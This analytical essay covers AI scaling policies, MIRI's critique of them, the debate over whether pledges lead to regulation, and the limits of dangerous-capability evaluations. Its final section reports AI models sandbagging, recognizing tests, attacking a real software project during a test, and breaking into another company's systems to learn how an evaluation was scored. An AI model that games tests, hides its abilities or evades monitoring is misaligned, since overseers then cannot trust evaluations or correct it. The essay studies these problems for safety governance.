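Soares's main objection was that the labs kept building stronger models by default, and that even the most conscientious gave only vague conditions for stopping. He thought the situation would be much less dire if developers promised not to scale up unless they really needed to, and stated in advance what would count as needing to.

People who commented on the review discussed this as a question about the burden of proof, a phrase that can cover two different rules. Suppose the tests on the imaginary Juniper are inconclusive. Under a typical scaling policy, the developer continues because nobody has shown that Juniper is dangerous. If the burden of proof were on the developer, it would have to stop until it could show that Juniper was safe. Soares's proposal is stricter than either rule, because the developer would need a reason to build something more capable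 even if Juniper seemed safe.

The first scaling policy, which Anthropic (2023) had adopted in September, moved slightly towards the stricter rules. The company wrote that its higher safety levels might require affirmative evidence that a model was safe, but admitted that nobody could generally produce it yet. For the next generation of models, the policy imposed extra duties only if testing revealed warning signs.

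One commenter agreed that putting the burden of proof on developers was probably safer, but said people might be able to get evidence of safety only by doing the scaling that the rule forbids. Anthropic gives a similar reason for building near-human systems to study. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants developers to stop now and resume once they have shown their systems are safe. It matters less to Soares, who wanted an indefinite pause and had little hope that alignment research would justify ending it soon.

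Soares also asked what would happen if a policy worked as intended. Suppose the tests trigger and the leading labs announce that they can't safely go on, but small research groups are close behind. If solving the problem takes longer than the labs' lead lasts, the dangerous technology becomes cheap and widely available while the careful companies wait. Soares did not expect the problems to be easy to solve, and he had seen little discussion of what to do in this case. No lab could fix this by improving its own policy. He included a plan for "the brink" in a list of government measures he considered more important than company policies.

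### Actuaries and a risk premium

Soares's list also included independent risk assessment. Under the arrangements he was reviewing, each company described its own precautions, and he expected them all to say they were being careful enough. He proposed that a panel of independent actuaries estimate how much danger each major lab was creating, separately from any benefits it might bring.

Governments could use the estimates to decide whether a lab should be allowed to continue. In principle, they could also set a risk premium, a kind of insurance payment that the lab would make straight away to the people it was endangering. Ordinary insurance pays out after a disaster, so it could not compensate anyone for human extinction.

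To use invented figures, suppose the panel puts the chance that a new model will kill everyone at 1 in 10,000, and values each life at $1 million. The lab would owe every person on Earth a premium of $100, or about $800 billion altogether. If the panel's estimate of the risk were anywhere near MIRI's own, no company could pay. Soares noted that a fully correct scheme would also have to hold money for people who might never be born, because otherwise those alive today could profit by gambling with other people's futures.

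The proposal would make a lab count harm to outsiders as one of its costs, which none of the written policies did. It is much less clear whether the actuaries could calculate the premium. Insurers can usually estimate the risk of a house fire from records of earlier fires, but no such records exist for human extinction. The panel would have to judge how likely alignment was to fail, which is the question MIRI and the labs disagree about. Soares doubted that companies or regulators could judge progress in alignment, and it is hard to see why actuaries would do better. He said the panel would need to be able to appreciate the risk of extinction, but he didn't explain how to find people who could.

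No lab has to pay a premium of this kind, but outsiders now grade the labs regularly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long called for strong action on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the July 2026 edition. They gave Anthropic a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. These grades are higher than an F, but they still fall short of what Soares wanted. The reviewers relied largely on public information, and four of the companies did not complete the institute's survey. A letter grade also does not measure how likely a disaster is.

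### What Soares and Gray praised

The review is less harsh than the six Fs suggest. Soares wrote that it was good for companies to start naming conditions under which they would pause, as a first step towards not advancing at all. He thought most of them were doing better than denying the main risks, and he called the government's request for written policies useful. He described the labs' approach as a recipe for disaster, but said it was more dignified than scaling recklessly without mentioning the danger.

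Gray considered OpenAI's plan to solve superintelligence alignment in four years "wildly unrealistic". But he greatly appreciated that OpenAI had acknowledged the problem and made a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, and he wanted other companies to do the same.

He was warmer still about Anthropic's policy in *Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP*, a separate piece under his online name. He praised Anthropic's promises to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause and to put one person in charge of ensuring that it kept its promises, which he thought showed real commitment. He thought the policy was substantially better than scaling without one and called it "a move towards adequacy". He also disclosed that several of his friends worked at Anthropic and that he and his spouse had a financial stake in OpenAI.

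### Yudkowsky's earlier yardstick

Soares wrote that none of the policies met a threshold of "basic sanity / minimal adequacy", but he did not define that threshold. Yudkowsky had described what he would consider adequate in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which he wrote in November 2017 and MIRI published in 2022. It covers everything about an organization trying to build AGI, not only its written policies. Yudkowsky used to complain that the field had no "good guy group", and the document is his answer to an AI researcher who asked him what one would look like.

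The first dimension is trustworthy command, which requires everyone in charge, including the board, to understand how difficult and dangerous alignment is. The second is closure, the ability to keep research secret, and the third is operational security, which stops spies from stealing it. The fourth is a credible commitment to the common good. The fifth is what Yudkowsky calls an alignment mindset. Somebody with technical control must understand alignment deeply enough to invent new safety measures as well as apply known ones. The sixth is having the resources to stay at least a year ahead of less careful competitors.

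Yudkowsky described several levels for each dimension, usually running from "token" through "improving" and "adequate" to "excellent", although he tended to think only in terms of adequate and inadequate. Opsec and closure are the easiest dimensions to compare with a written policy, and Anthropic's September 2023 policy addresses both.

At the token level of operational security, random people can't wander through the building. At the improving level, the project encrypts its data and an amateur can't steal it. At the adequate level, major governments can't steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort. All staff have passed checks like those for a government security clearance, and the AGI runs in a guarded server room with no connection to outside networks.

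In 2023 Anthropic judged that its models needed only ASL-2 protection. It promised to guard them against opportunistic attackers, limit access to the weights to people whose jobs required it, and watch for insider threats. That roughly matches Yudkowsky's "improving" level. For ASL-3, the next tier, it promised that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights, and that states could not do so "without significant expense". This comes close to Yudkowsky's "adequate" level on theft by governments. But that level also requires keeping the model on an isolated computer, which a company can't do while selling access to it over the internet, so even ASL-3 would not fully meet it.

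The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic. Yudkowsky was imagining a system that could destroy the world if someone removed its safety features, and ASL-3 was for much weaker models. A better comparison would be with ASL-4 or ASL-5, but Anthropic had not yet defined the protections for either.

Gray also worried about the timing of the move to ASL-3. Nobody knows which tier a model belongs in until it has been tested, so a lab with ASL-2 security might discover that it already had a model worth stealing, and news of a sudden pause could alert potential thieves. A commenter replied that Anthropic had dealt with this by setting its tests to trigger well before a model became dangerous. Gray agreed that these safety margins helped, but he thought it safer to have the stronger security in place before learning that a model needed it. He saw no obvious answer to whether researchers should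 go ahead if they thought the next step in scaling had a 10% chance of producing an ASL-3 model.

On closure, a project reaches the improving level when some of its people understand why certain ideas must stay secret and have formed a closed group with its leaders' support. At the adequate level, everyone on the project agrees with the secrecy, and people receive sensitive information only if they need it. For ASL-3, Anthropic promised to divide up knowledge of its training techniques and settings inside the company, which would meet part of the adequate standard. Readers can't tell from the policy whether the company meets the rest, because that depends on whether all staff agree with the secrecy.

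The alignment mindset is even harder to assess from outside. Yudkowsky wrote that people without it often cannot recognize it in others, and that in practice a new project would have to trust him or Soares to do the work, with a partial exception for Christiano. He admitted that he had no instructions that would let others improve without relying on particular people. If he is right about how rare this mindset is, a project might fail for lack of it, but outsiders can't use it to compare companies unless they already trust his judgement.

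### The argument over Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic had promised in its policy to pause scaling, delay releasing new models, or both, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the relevant level. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, part of Anthropic's response to the British government, described this promise as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Anthropic argued that the promise also gave it a reason to solve safety problems, because it could not continue scaling until it had solved them.

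In the comments on Soares's review, one reader rated Anthropic well above OpenAI because Anthropic had made concrete commitments. Another thought this gave Anthropic too much credit and quoted Oliver Habryka, who had argued that Anthropic's policy did not say when the company would stop scaling. In Habryka's view, Anthropic had only promised to put certain security measures in place before scaling further, and was confident it could do so whenever it liked, so no discovery about a model would force it to stop for long.

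The second reader made the same complaint about ASL-4. Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 before training models beyond the point that triggered its ASL-3 tests, but had not promised that the definition would be good. In theory, it could publish a short post of general plans and keep training. The reader wanted commitments that outsiders could check, such as solving a specific alignment problem and verifying the solution by an agreed method. For security, Anthropic could have stated how much a state would have to spend to steal a model and let an independent team test the claim. At the time, a prediction market put the chance that Anthropic would pause for at least a month at 35%, which the reader took as some evidence that the security promises were firmer than they looked.

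A defender replied that the policy was supposed to work this way, because it gave companies a strong reason to prepare their safeguards early enough that they never had to pause. The defender accepted that the section on ASL-4 was only a promise to write the rules later, but thought it sensible to write them in stages because nobody could predict very far ahead.

Soares's complaint about vague conditions is much fairer as a criticism of the later stages of Anthropic's policy than of the first. The policy set a measurable trigger for one danger. A model would count as ASL-3 if it passed at least half of a listed set of tasks testing for early signs of the ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic also promised to stop training if its protections were not ready, but it left itself a lot of freedom to decide what would be enough to start again, especially at the levels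 that worried MIRI most.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which analyzes the 2026 version of the policy, treats the version it replaced as a real commitment to pause if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place. Gray had also taken that commitment seriously, but he warned that the approach might get Anthropic safely from ASL-2 to ASL-3 and so persuade everyone that it would also work for models capable of disempowering humanity.

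## Whether conditional pledges lead to regulation or replace it

Gray worried about what people would conclude if Anthropic's policy worked at first. In autumn 2023, other people concerned about AI risk were debating a political version of the same question. Supporters of scaling policies thought the pledges would make it easier for governments to regulate AI. Critics thought governments would accept the pledges instead of regulating, and that a halt would become harder to get.

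Three people made much of the public case for the policies that October, and two of them had ties to Anthropic. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger disclosed that he worked at the company and had helped draft its policy. He had previously been a research fellow at MIRI for three years. Christiano, who set out his views in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), had been refining and promoting the idea. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had spent much of the previous few months helping get such policies adopted. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

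None of the three thought AI development was on a safe course. Karnofsky put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similar, at 10% to 90% if developers built advanced AI soon and in roughly the current way. He wrote that if it were all up to him, the world would pause immediately. Christiano thought a lasting, enforced global pause that also covered chip production would reduce the risk more than scaling policies could, but he didn't want it to be the only option because it would be costly and politically difficult. Both were therefore fairly close to MIRI on what an ideal world would do.

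### The case for a pledge with a trigger

Suppose one person expects dangerous AI within two years and another thinks it will never arrive. They won't agree to stop development today, but they might agree that a developer should stop if its model can help a novice make a pathogen and the developer can't prevent that. If the second person is right, the rule will never require a developer to stop.

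Karnofsky hoped to build a coalition on this basis that would include people who found the risks far-fetched, people who expected safety research to keep up, and people who thought the risks were small compared with the danger of the United States losing its lead. Hubinger added supporters of openly published models, since a rule of this kind would not restrict those models below the threshold. One of Karnofsky's readers objected that this was a compromise only with people less worried than Karnofsky. He accepted that description but thought that compromising with people who wanted less caution was the most likely way to make progress.

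Hubinger also argued that a pledge about a future model is easier to win than a stop, because companies and governments give up possible future gains more readily than gains they already have. He thought early successes would make later ones more likely, just as American presidents tend to gain influence by getting laws passed rather than just using it up. He complained that people calling for a pause had no coherent policy, since they rarely explained what would end it. If they had a condition in mind, he wrote, they should ask for a scaling policy that included it. Even if they wanted a full stop, he thought the best route was a scaling policy with conditions that were practically impossible to meet.

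Some of his readers thought he was asking for more precision than anyone could honestly give. One commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* proposed resuming development when scientists had a much clearer idea of how to build AGI without a large risk of extinction. The commenter argued that nobody could yet turn that condition into a benchmark, so the terms of a pause had to stay vague for now.

The most important part of the case for responsible scaling policies was that voluntary rules would make it easier to pass laws. Hubinger hoped that companies would first promise to stop at certain levels of ability, and admit that they did not yet know how to show that a model capable of taking over was safe. Governments would then make the promises compulsory. By the time models became that capable, researchers would have found ways to understand a model well enough to rule out hidden deception,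 and governments would require developers to pass a test of that understanding before going further. Hubinger presented this as one way things could go well, and did not expect it to happen by default.

Christiano thought governments were good at dealing with an industry in which 80% of companies had accepted a safety standard and the other 20% were ignoring it. He also thought the policies would show regulators what companies could already do, give them procedures to build on, and make it more respectable to say that AI needed serious precautions. He acknowledged that he was not a policy expert, but he thought people with more expertise broadly agreed. If he had thought the pledges would make regulation harder, he would have had "significant reservations" about them.

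All three said that pledges alone would not be enough. The original proposal, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), also describes them as a first step that companies could take by themselves if they were worried. METR edited the proposal after critics asked it to distinguish more clearly between voluntary measures and the rules governments should adopt.

Karnofsky responded to the worry that governments would settle for the pledges. He argued that if the public strongly supported tough regulation, politicians would treat the industry's commitments as a minimum. If it didn't, a conditional promise to pause was much better than nothing. This argument works as long as the pledges don't affect public support, but his critics thought they would reduce support for anything tougher.

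### The case that pledges delay a halt

People outside MIRI made this argument most directly. Simeon Campos, who worked on AI safety standards and wrote online as simeon_c (2023), predicted in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* that companies would push governments to adopt a weak version of the policies. He expected politicians to accept it because they would struggle to tell a weak version from a strong one and would like the idea that they didn't have to choose between safety and progress.

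Campos compared the policies with ordinary risk management, in which an organization decides how much risk is acceptable and then shows that its risk is below that level. American regulators, for example, require nuclear reactor designers to show that serious damage to the core should happen less than once in 10,000 years. Anthropic's policy contained no such figure. It described some dangers as "unlikely" with no indication of whether that meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. Campos wanted companies to rename the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and state at the top that governments should not adopt them as law.

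The word "responsible" bothered several people who otherwise liked the policies. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a dialogue between a critic and a more sympathetic researcher, the critic quotes James Payor's complaint that the name assumes companies can scale responsibly and have no reason to stop. Payor thought the name would make it harder to coordinate a stop. The sympathetic researcher agreed that it was misleading but wasn't sure it mattered much. Christiano thought people could reasonably object to calling a 1% risk of extinction responsible.

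Connor Leahy, head of the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who signed as Gabe claimed that the policies were already hurting their campaign for a stop (Leahy and Gabe, 2023). They wrote that companies cited the policies against them in conversations with politicians and investors, as evidence that there was an acceptable way to continue and that most of the AI safety community supported it. They also accused people in that community of lying by promoting scaling policies in public while privately believing that a sane world would stop.

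The accusation of lying in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* was unfair to Christiano and Karnofsky, who both wrote that month that they would prefer a pause. Christiano replied in the comments that he had never hidden his views and had often said that building AI later and more slowly would be safer. Another reader pointed out that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15.

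Leahy and Gabe had better evidence for their claim about how people were using the policies. While explaining Anthropic's policy on a podcast that October, Amodei described an indefinite or temporary stop as an "extreme position" that didn't make much sense to him (quoted in a comment on Hubinger's post). METR had called its proposal a pragmatic middle ground. Whatever the supporters intended, the policies gave companies a moderate position that made a halt look extreme by comparison.

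MIRI's own staff concentrated more on what the policies left out. In the review MIRI published at the end of the month, Soares objected to the premise that anyone could scale responsibly. Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025), also speaking for themselves, later examined five companies' policies in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. None of the five had stated how much risk it was willing to leave in place or described a process for estimating it.

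Collman and colleagues suspected that this was deliberate. They expected an honest estimate to put off investors and make politicians ask whether the frontier labs should be allowed to exist. Their version of the claim that the policies reassure governments is that a company appears to be managing the risk but never has to publish the number that would alarm people. They accepted that outsiders would dispute any figure a company gave, but they wanted that argument to happen in public, or at least in front of regulators with the power to stop dangerous research.

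A weak policy does more harm if political attention is scarce. One of Karnofsky's readers thought it was, arguing that the British government wanted something substantial to announce at its summit, and that if companies offered it a weak solution, the chance to get a stronger one might be gone. Hubinger thought the opposite. In his reply to Campos, he wrote that new opportunities to pass laws would keep arising in quick succession as AI became more important to the economy. He thought Campos could disagree only by expecting AI to become dangerous extremely soon. MIRI had more reason than most to side with the critics on this point, because its leaders feared there might not be many years left to correct a weak first law.

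### What a policy would leave behind

Christiano wrote that a very good scaling policy, well implemented, might reduce the risk tenfold. The sympathetic researcher in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* was less confident but thought a fivefold reduction might be achievable, adding "Idk". A sceptic in the comments on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* found the tenfold figure "wild" and, after some argument, settled on a factor of about 1.25. The table applies each reduction to three starting risks.

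| Risk without a policy | Reduced tenfold | Reduced fivefold | Reduced 1.25-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 19% | 76% |

Even the best result in the table is a 1% chance of catastrophe. With eight billion people in the world, a 1% risk of extinction means 80 million deaths on average. A reader of Hubinger's post used the same arithmetic to argue for an immediate moratorium, because nobody could be confident that the next tenfold increase in computing power carried less risk than that. Christiano agreed that a tenfold reduction would leave a lot of risk, and that a more pessimistic person might still see a 10% chance of catastrophe after every developer had adopted a very good policy.

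His figure also depends on much more than the policies companies have published. In reply to the sceptic, Christiano said he was "absolutely imagining" international coordination to regulate AI, including export controls against countries that refused to take part. He thought this would still take much less political will than a global moratorium. So the tenfold reduction isn't an estimate of what Anthropic's policy achieves, or of what voluntary policies could achieve if every company had one.

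MIRI would put itself near the bottom row, but it would not accept the 9.5%, which assumes that a policy cuts the risk tenfold. If developers would cause 100 catastrophes without intervention, the policy would have to prevent 90 of them. It could do this if tests gave a clear warning in 95 cases and the response prevented disaster in 95% of those. But if tests gave a warning in only half the cases, and the response worked in only half of those, the policy would prevent 25 of the 100 catastrophes. A starting risk of 95% would fall only to about 71%.

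MIRI's reasons for a high starting risk are also reasons to expect few warnings and poor responses. If a capable model can hide its goals, a catastrophe is more likely and a test is less likely to predict it. If nobody knows how to align such a model, developers who do get a warning have no good way to fix the problem. Collman and colleagues estimate that the total risk is high and the safeguards' reliability is low. It would therefore be a mistake to combine MIRI's estimate of the danger with Christiano's estimate of what a policy can do about it.

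The sceptic who chose 1.25 argued similarly that if alignment is fairly easy, developers will probably solve it anyway, and if it is extremely hard, a pause of a few years won't be enough. On this view, a policy makes a large difference only between those extremes. Christiano replied that a good policy would force a much longer pause if alignment proved very hard, and that a world willing to pause a $10 trillion industry would also put perhaps a thousand times more effort into the problem. Even if that effort failed, he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that people could hold off for many years, until other technologies or better institutions arrived. He worried much more that developers would fail to adopt good policies or implement them well than that they would miss the warning signs.

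These factors also affect how much it matters if pledges make a halt less likely. The harshest version of the critics' claim is that adopting scaling policies ends all hope of a halt. If that is true, and a halt would remove the whole risk, policies that reduce the risk tenfold would still be worth having unless a halt had more than a 90% chance of happening without them. The threshold is 80% with a fivefold reduction and 20% with the sceptic's. The starting risk does not affect these thresholds, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison.

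A person who thinks the policies do very little should therefore worry about losing even a small chance of a halt, whereas Christiano could reasonably worry much less. This generously assumes that a halt would remove the whole risk. The sceptic once forecast that even a strong treaty would lower the chance of catastrophe only from about 60% to 50%, but withdrew the forecast in March 2026.

### What governments did next

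Four later agreements and laws make it possible to check some of these predictions. Suppose Juniper, the imaginary model from earlier, has crossed a threshold its developer set, but the safeguards are not ready and the developer wants to carry on anyway.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies from several countries, including China, promised to name the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. On paper, this was the promise that supporters of scaling policies wanted. But it was voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds. If a company broke the promise, others could embarrass it but not force it to stop.

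Hubinger hoped that as many labs as possible would adopt policies, but only Anthropic had one when he wrote. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments. This was progress, but well short of the 80% in his example, and the policies varied in how much they promised.

The European Union came closest to imposing a binding duty to stop. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce the most serious risks. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that companies can sign to show how they will comply. Signatories agree to keep developing, releasing or using a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must first take further measures, which can include withholding or withdrawing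 the model.

Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the duties in the Act apply whether or not a company signs. The Commission can fine companies that break them and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. European regulators would therefore have legal grounds to act against Juniper's developer. This would be harder if the developer had chosen a very high threshold, because companies propose their own criteria for acceptable risk. At the start of 2025, a commenter on Hubinger's post called the Act the nearest thing to a legally enforced scaling policy, but doubted that the EU had enough leverage over technology companies to make it last.

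In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after heavy opposition from the AI industry. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict law that required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. A company that broke its own framework could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

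California's SB 53 did not set a level of danger at which a company had to stop, but if a company's own framework included a promise to stop, the state could penalize it for carrying on. The company could avoid this by changing the framework first, provided that it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026 Anthropic changed its policy to make its promises to delay depend on what its competitors did, a change that Karnofsky defended.

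In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. None of these measures would require Juniper's developer to stop. An auditor might usefully discover that the developer had ignored its threshold, but Collman and colleagues also wanted the people checking a company's estimates to be able to halt its research.

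The supporters were right that voluntary policies would give lawmakers something to build on. Both the European code and SB 53 call for much the same kind of document that Anthropic first published in 2023. One reader of the Seoul commitments had predicted this fairly well. The reader compared them to a voluntary agreement among water companies to assess the risk of sewage spills, where a government could later require the same assessments and make companies publish them.

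But lawmakers mostly adopted the paperwork requirements, and much less of the obligation to stop. None of the four measures requires developers to show that they understand a powerful model before building a stronger one, which was the test that mattered most to Hubinger. A commenter who returned to Hubinger's post some years later concluded that companies had made the voluntary commitments but regulation had not followed, except perhaps in Europe. Campos's prediction that governments would adopt a weak version looks reasonably accurate for California and the White House.

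The evidence that the pledges delayed a halt is much weaker. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. No government ordered one. Anthropic published the first scaling policy six months later, so governments were unwilling to impose even a short pause before any such policy existed to reassure them. The companies' opposition to SB 1047 also explains its failure more directly than misplaced trust in their pledges does. The pledges may have made politicians less willing to consider a halt later, as Leahy and Gabe's account suggests, but both are campaigners, and their account can't show what governments would otherwise have done.

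## What tests for dangerous capabilities can and cannot show

Someone has to determine when a model has become dangerous, whether a company promises to stop at that point or a government orders it to. Scaling policies rely on capability evaluations for this. In late 2024 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published two papers on how much anyone can safely conclude from such tests. Lisa Thiergart, who had argued that MIRI should aim technical evidence at regulators, wrote them with Peter Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote for Mechanize). *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions a developer makes when it treats a test result as evidence of safety. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) covers what testers could achieve with much more effort and what would remain impossible regardless of effort.

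### Lower and upper bounds

If Juniper, the imaginary model, breaks into a computer during a test, its developer knows that it can do at least that much. This lower bound on Juniper's abilities is still hard to apply outside the test. If a model answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly, testers can expect about the same score on similar questions, but real attackers don't choose their tasks from a standard set.

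A failed test is much harder to interpret. Juniper may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to draw it out. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, where GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organizes its work. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt, and all of them when it had several.

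Better testing reduces this problem, but testers have no principled way of knowing when they have found everything a model can do, so they can't establish an upper bound on its abilities. Anthropic conceded this in its 2023 policy. It tried to account for abilities that tests had missed by counting a model as ASL-3 if further work costing less than 1% of its training cost would make it dangerous. But this covered only the techniques Anthropic knew about at the time, which did not include Naptime's new scaffolding.

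The missing upper bound matters less for misuse. A terrorist can use only the abilities that people manage to draw out of a model, so testers just have to be better at drawing them out than the terrorist is. Testers can gain an advantage by testing a version without safety training, or by training it specifically for the dangerous task, while customers get only monitored access. They lose most of that advantage if someone steals the weights. Barnett and Thiergart thought that testers could probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a hostile state, and that the tests of 2024 were very likely missing important dangers.

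If the worry is that Juniper will act on its own, testers need to do more than outdo a human attacker, because Juniper might be much better at using its abilities than any tester is at finding them.

### The assumptions behind a reassuring result

Suppose Juniper fails every dangerous task its developer sets. To conclude that Juniper is safe to release, the developer has to assume three things:

1. The testers have thought of every way Juniper could cause serious harm.
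2. A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real thing.
3. The testers have drawn out enough of Juniper's ability.

Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse, with a lot of expert help. They don't see how to justify them for a model acting on its own, which might find a way to cause harm that no person had considered, or succeed by a method that doesn't need the skills being tested.

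A developer who wants to know whether it can safely train Juniper's successor has to assume more. The usual method is to test for precursors, easier abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. This adds seven assumptions, some of them harder versions of the three above:

1. The testers have thought of every new way the successor could cause harm.
2. The test tasks are a good measure of the precursors.
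3. No model can gain the dangerous ability without gaining the precursors.
4. The testers have drawn out Juniper's precursor abilities adequately.
5. The gap between the precursors and the dangerous ability is large enough, and the tests frequent enough, to give a warning in time.
6. The developer is tracking everything that makes its models more capable, including data and algorithms as well as computing power.
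7. The testers can turn all this into accurate forecasts.

A developer may be able to track the inputs, since it knows what it has changed. The assumptions about the order of abilities and the gap between them are much harder to justify. A model will probably write simple programs before it writes complicated ones with hidden flaws, but nobody has a general method for predicting which abilities come first. A precursor and a dangerous ability could also arrive together if both depended on a third skill. Forecasters could earn trust by making correct predictions over several generations of models, but few generations may remain before models become dangerous.

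Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and justify each one, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. Outside experts would review the justifications. Regulators could then forbid further development if the tests revealed too much danger, or if the developer could not justify relying on them.

This would put the burden of proof on the developer. If the tests found nothing, the developer would have to show that they would probably have detected a danger before it could continue. For high-risk systems, Barnett and Thiergart want the assumptions to hold "with very high probability", and they think nobody can currently justify several of them for models acting on their own. They present the proposal as a practical step towards transparency, but a regulator who applied it strictly might have to halt frontier development. The proposal also needs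 experts who can tell a good justification from a bad one, a weakness it shares with Soares's panel of actuaries.

### What a model can do and what it is inclined to do

A capability evaluation tests what Juniper could do if it tried, not what it is inclined to try, which Barnett and Thiergart call its propensities. Similarly, a chemistry exam might show that a pharmacist knows enough to poison a customer, but it wouldn't show whether the pharmacist is likely to do so.

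While models are too weak to do much damage, a developer can mostly ignore their propensities and argue that they are safe because they are incapable. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, said in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025) that this argument was getting harder to make for almost every danger. He described AI research tasks on which METR had given researchers from top labs eight hours each. AI agents already did about as well as the researchers had in their first two hours. Painter expected developers to have to rely instead on monitoring, internal controls and alignment. This is close to MIRI's diagnosis, although MIRI is much less hopeful about finding good evidence of alignment.

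One way to test propensities is a honeypot, a situation in which a model appears to have a chance to do harm unnoticed. Barnett and Thiergart think honeypots can reveal misalignment but can't provide robust evidence of alignment, because a model that doesn't take the chance may be well behaved or may have realized that it was being tested.

A misaligned model could also deliberately do poorly on capability tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can sometimes counter this by training the model on examples of the task, which should make it show what it can do. But they have no such examples for skills that no human has.

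In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart treated it as a possibility that models would recognize tests, and by 2026 models were doing so. After one of its July tests led to an attack on a real software project, the UK AI Security Institute replayed the scenario and reported that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested. The newer models may be better behaved in general, or they may have attacked less because they thought someone was watching. The institute could see when a model mentioned a test, but a model might recognize one without mentioning it.

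Models that recognize a test don't always behave better either. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems that same month, METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Anthropic had foreseen part of the problem in 2023, when it wrote that tests of ASL-4 models should consider whether a model could systematically undermine the evaluation.

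### How much a safety margin covers

In the 2023 exchange with Gray about safety margins, the commenter who defended Anthropic's policy said that failing to notice a dangerous ability was an engineering problem, which developers could solve with more sensitive tests. The commenter was more worried about the next step, when a lab had to show that a model with dangerous abilities was still safe.

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. The company aimed for a sixfold safety margin, so that a test would trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model became dangerous.

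Suppose the tests trigger at 100 units of effective compute and the danger begins at 600. In the worst case, the developer tests Juniper at 99 units and finds nothing. The next test is due at 396 units, about a third below the danger level. Juniper's effective compute can then grow by another half while the testers work. If the developer missed that test, the next would come at 1,584 units, well past the danger level. The margin therefore covers one full interval between tests, with a little to spare.

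Anthropic also scored its tests of autonomy cautiously. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and set off the alarm if it passed at least half the tasks. If attempts were independent, a model with a true success rate of 10% on every task would have a 65% chance of passing each one, and about a 77% chance of setting off the alarm on the five example tasks the policy listed. This scoring is far more sensitive than allowing a single attempt, but it would still miss such a model almost a quarter of the time.

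In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated for METR that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The table shows how long the margin in each part of Anthropic's scheme would last if effective compute grew at the same rate as time horizons. The last column shows the effect of a further doubling in pace, a speed-up about as large as METR had recently estimated at Anthropic.

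| Growth | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold: left over after one interval | 2.1 months | 1.1 months |
| Fourfold: the interval between tests | 7.2 months | 3.6 months |
| Sixfold: the whole margin | 9.3 months | 4.7 months |

At the slower rate, a developer testing every three months would get about three chances to notice a problem before the margin ran out, so the margin isn't obviously too small for today's pace. The main constraint is the time left for testing in the worst case, since Anthropic warned that serious evaluations could take a long time. Two months may well be enough, but one month might not be.

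These figures are only a rough guide, because effective compute and time horizons are different units and nobody has established how to convert between them. The margin would last twice as long if every doubling of effective compute quadrupled the time horizon, and half as long if it took two doublings of effective compute to double the time horizon.

The same multiple of time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that the step from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A sixfold margin could therefore represent a lot of progress at one level and little at another.

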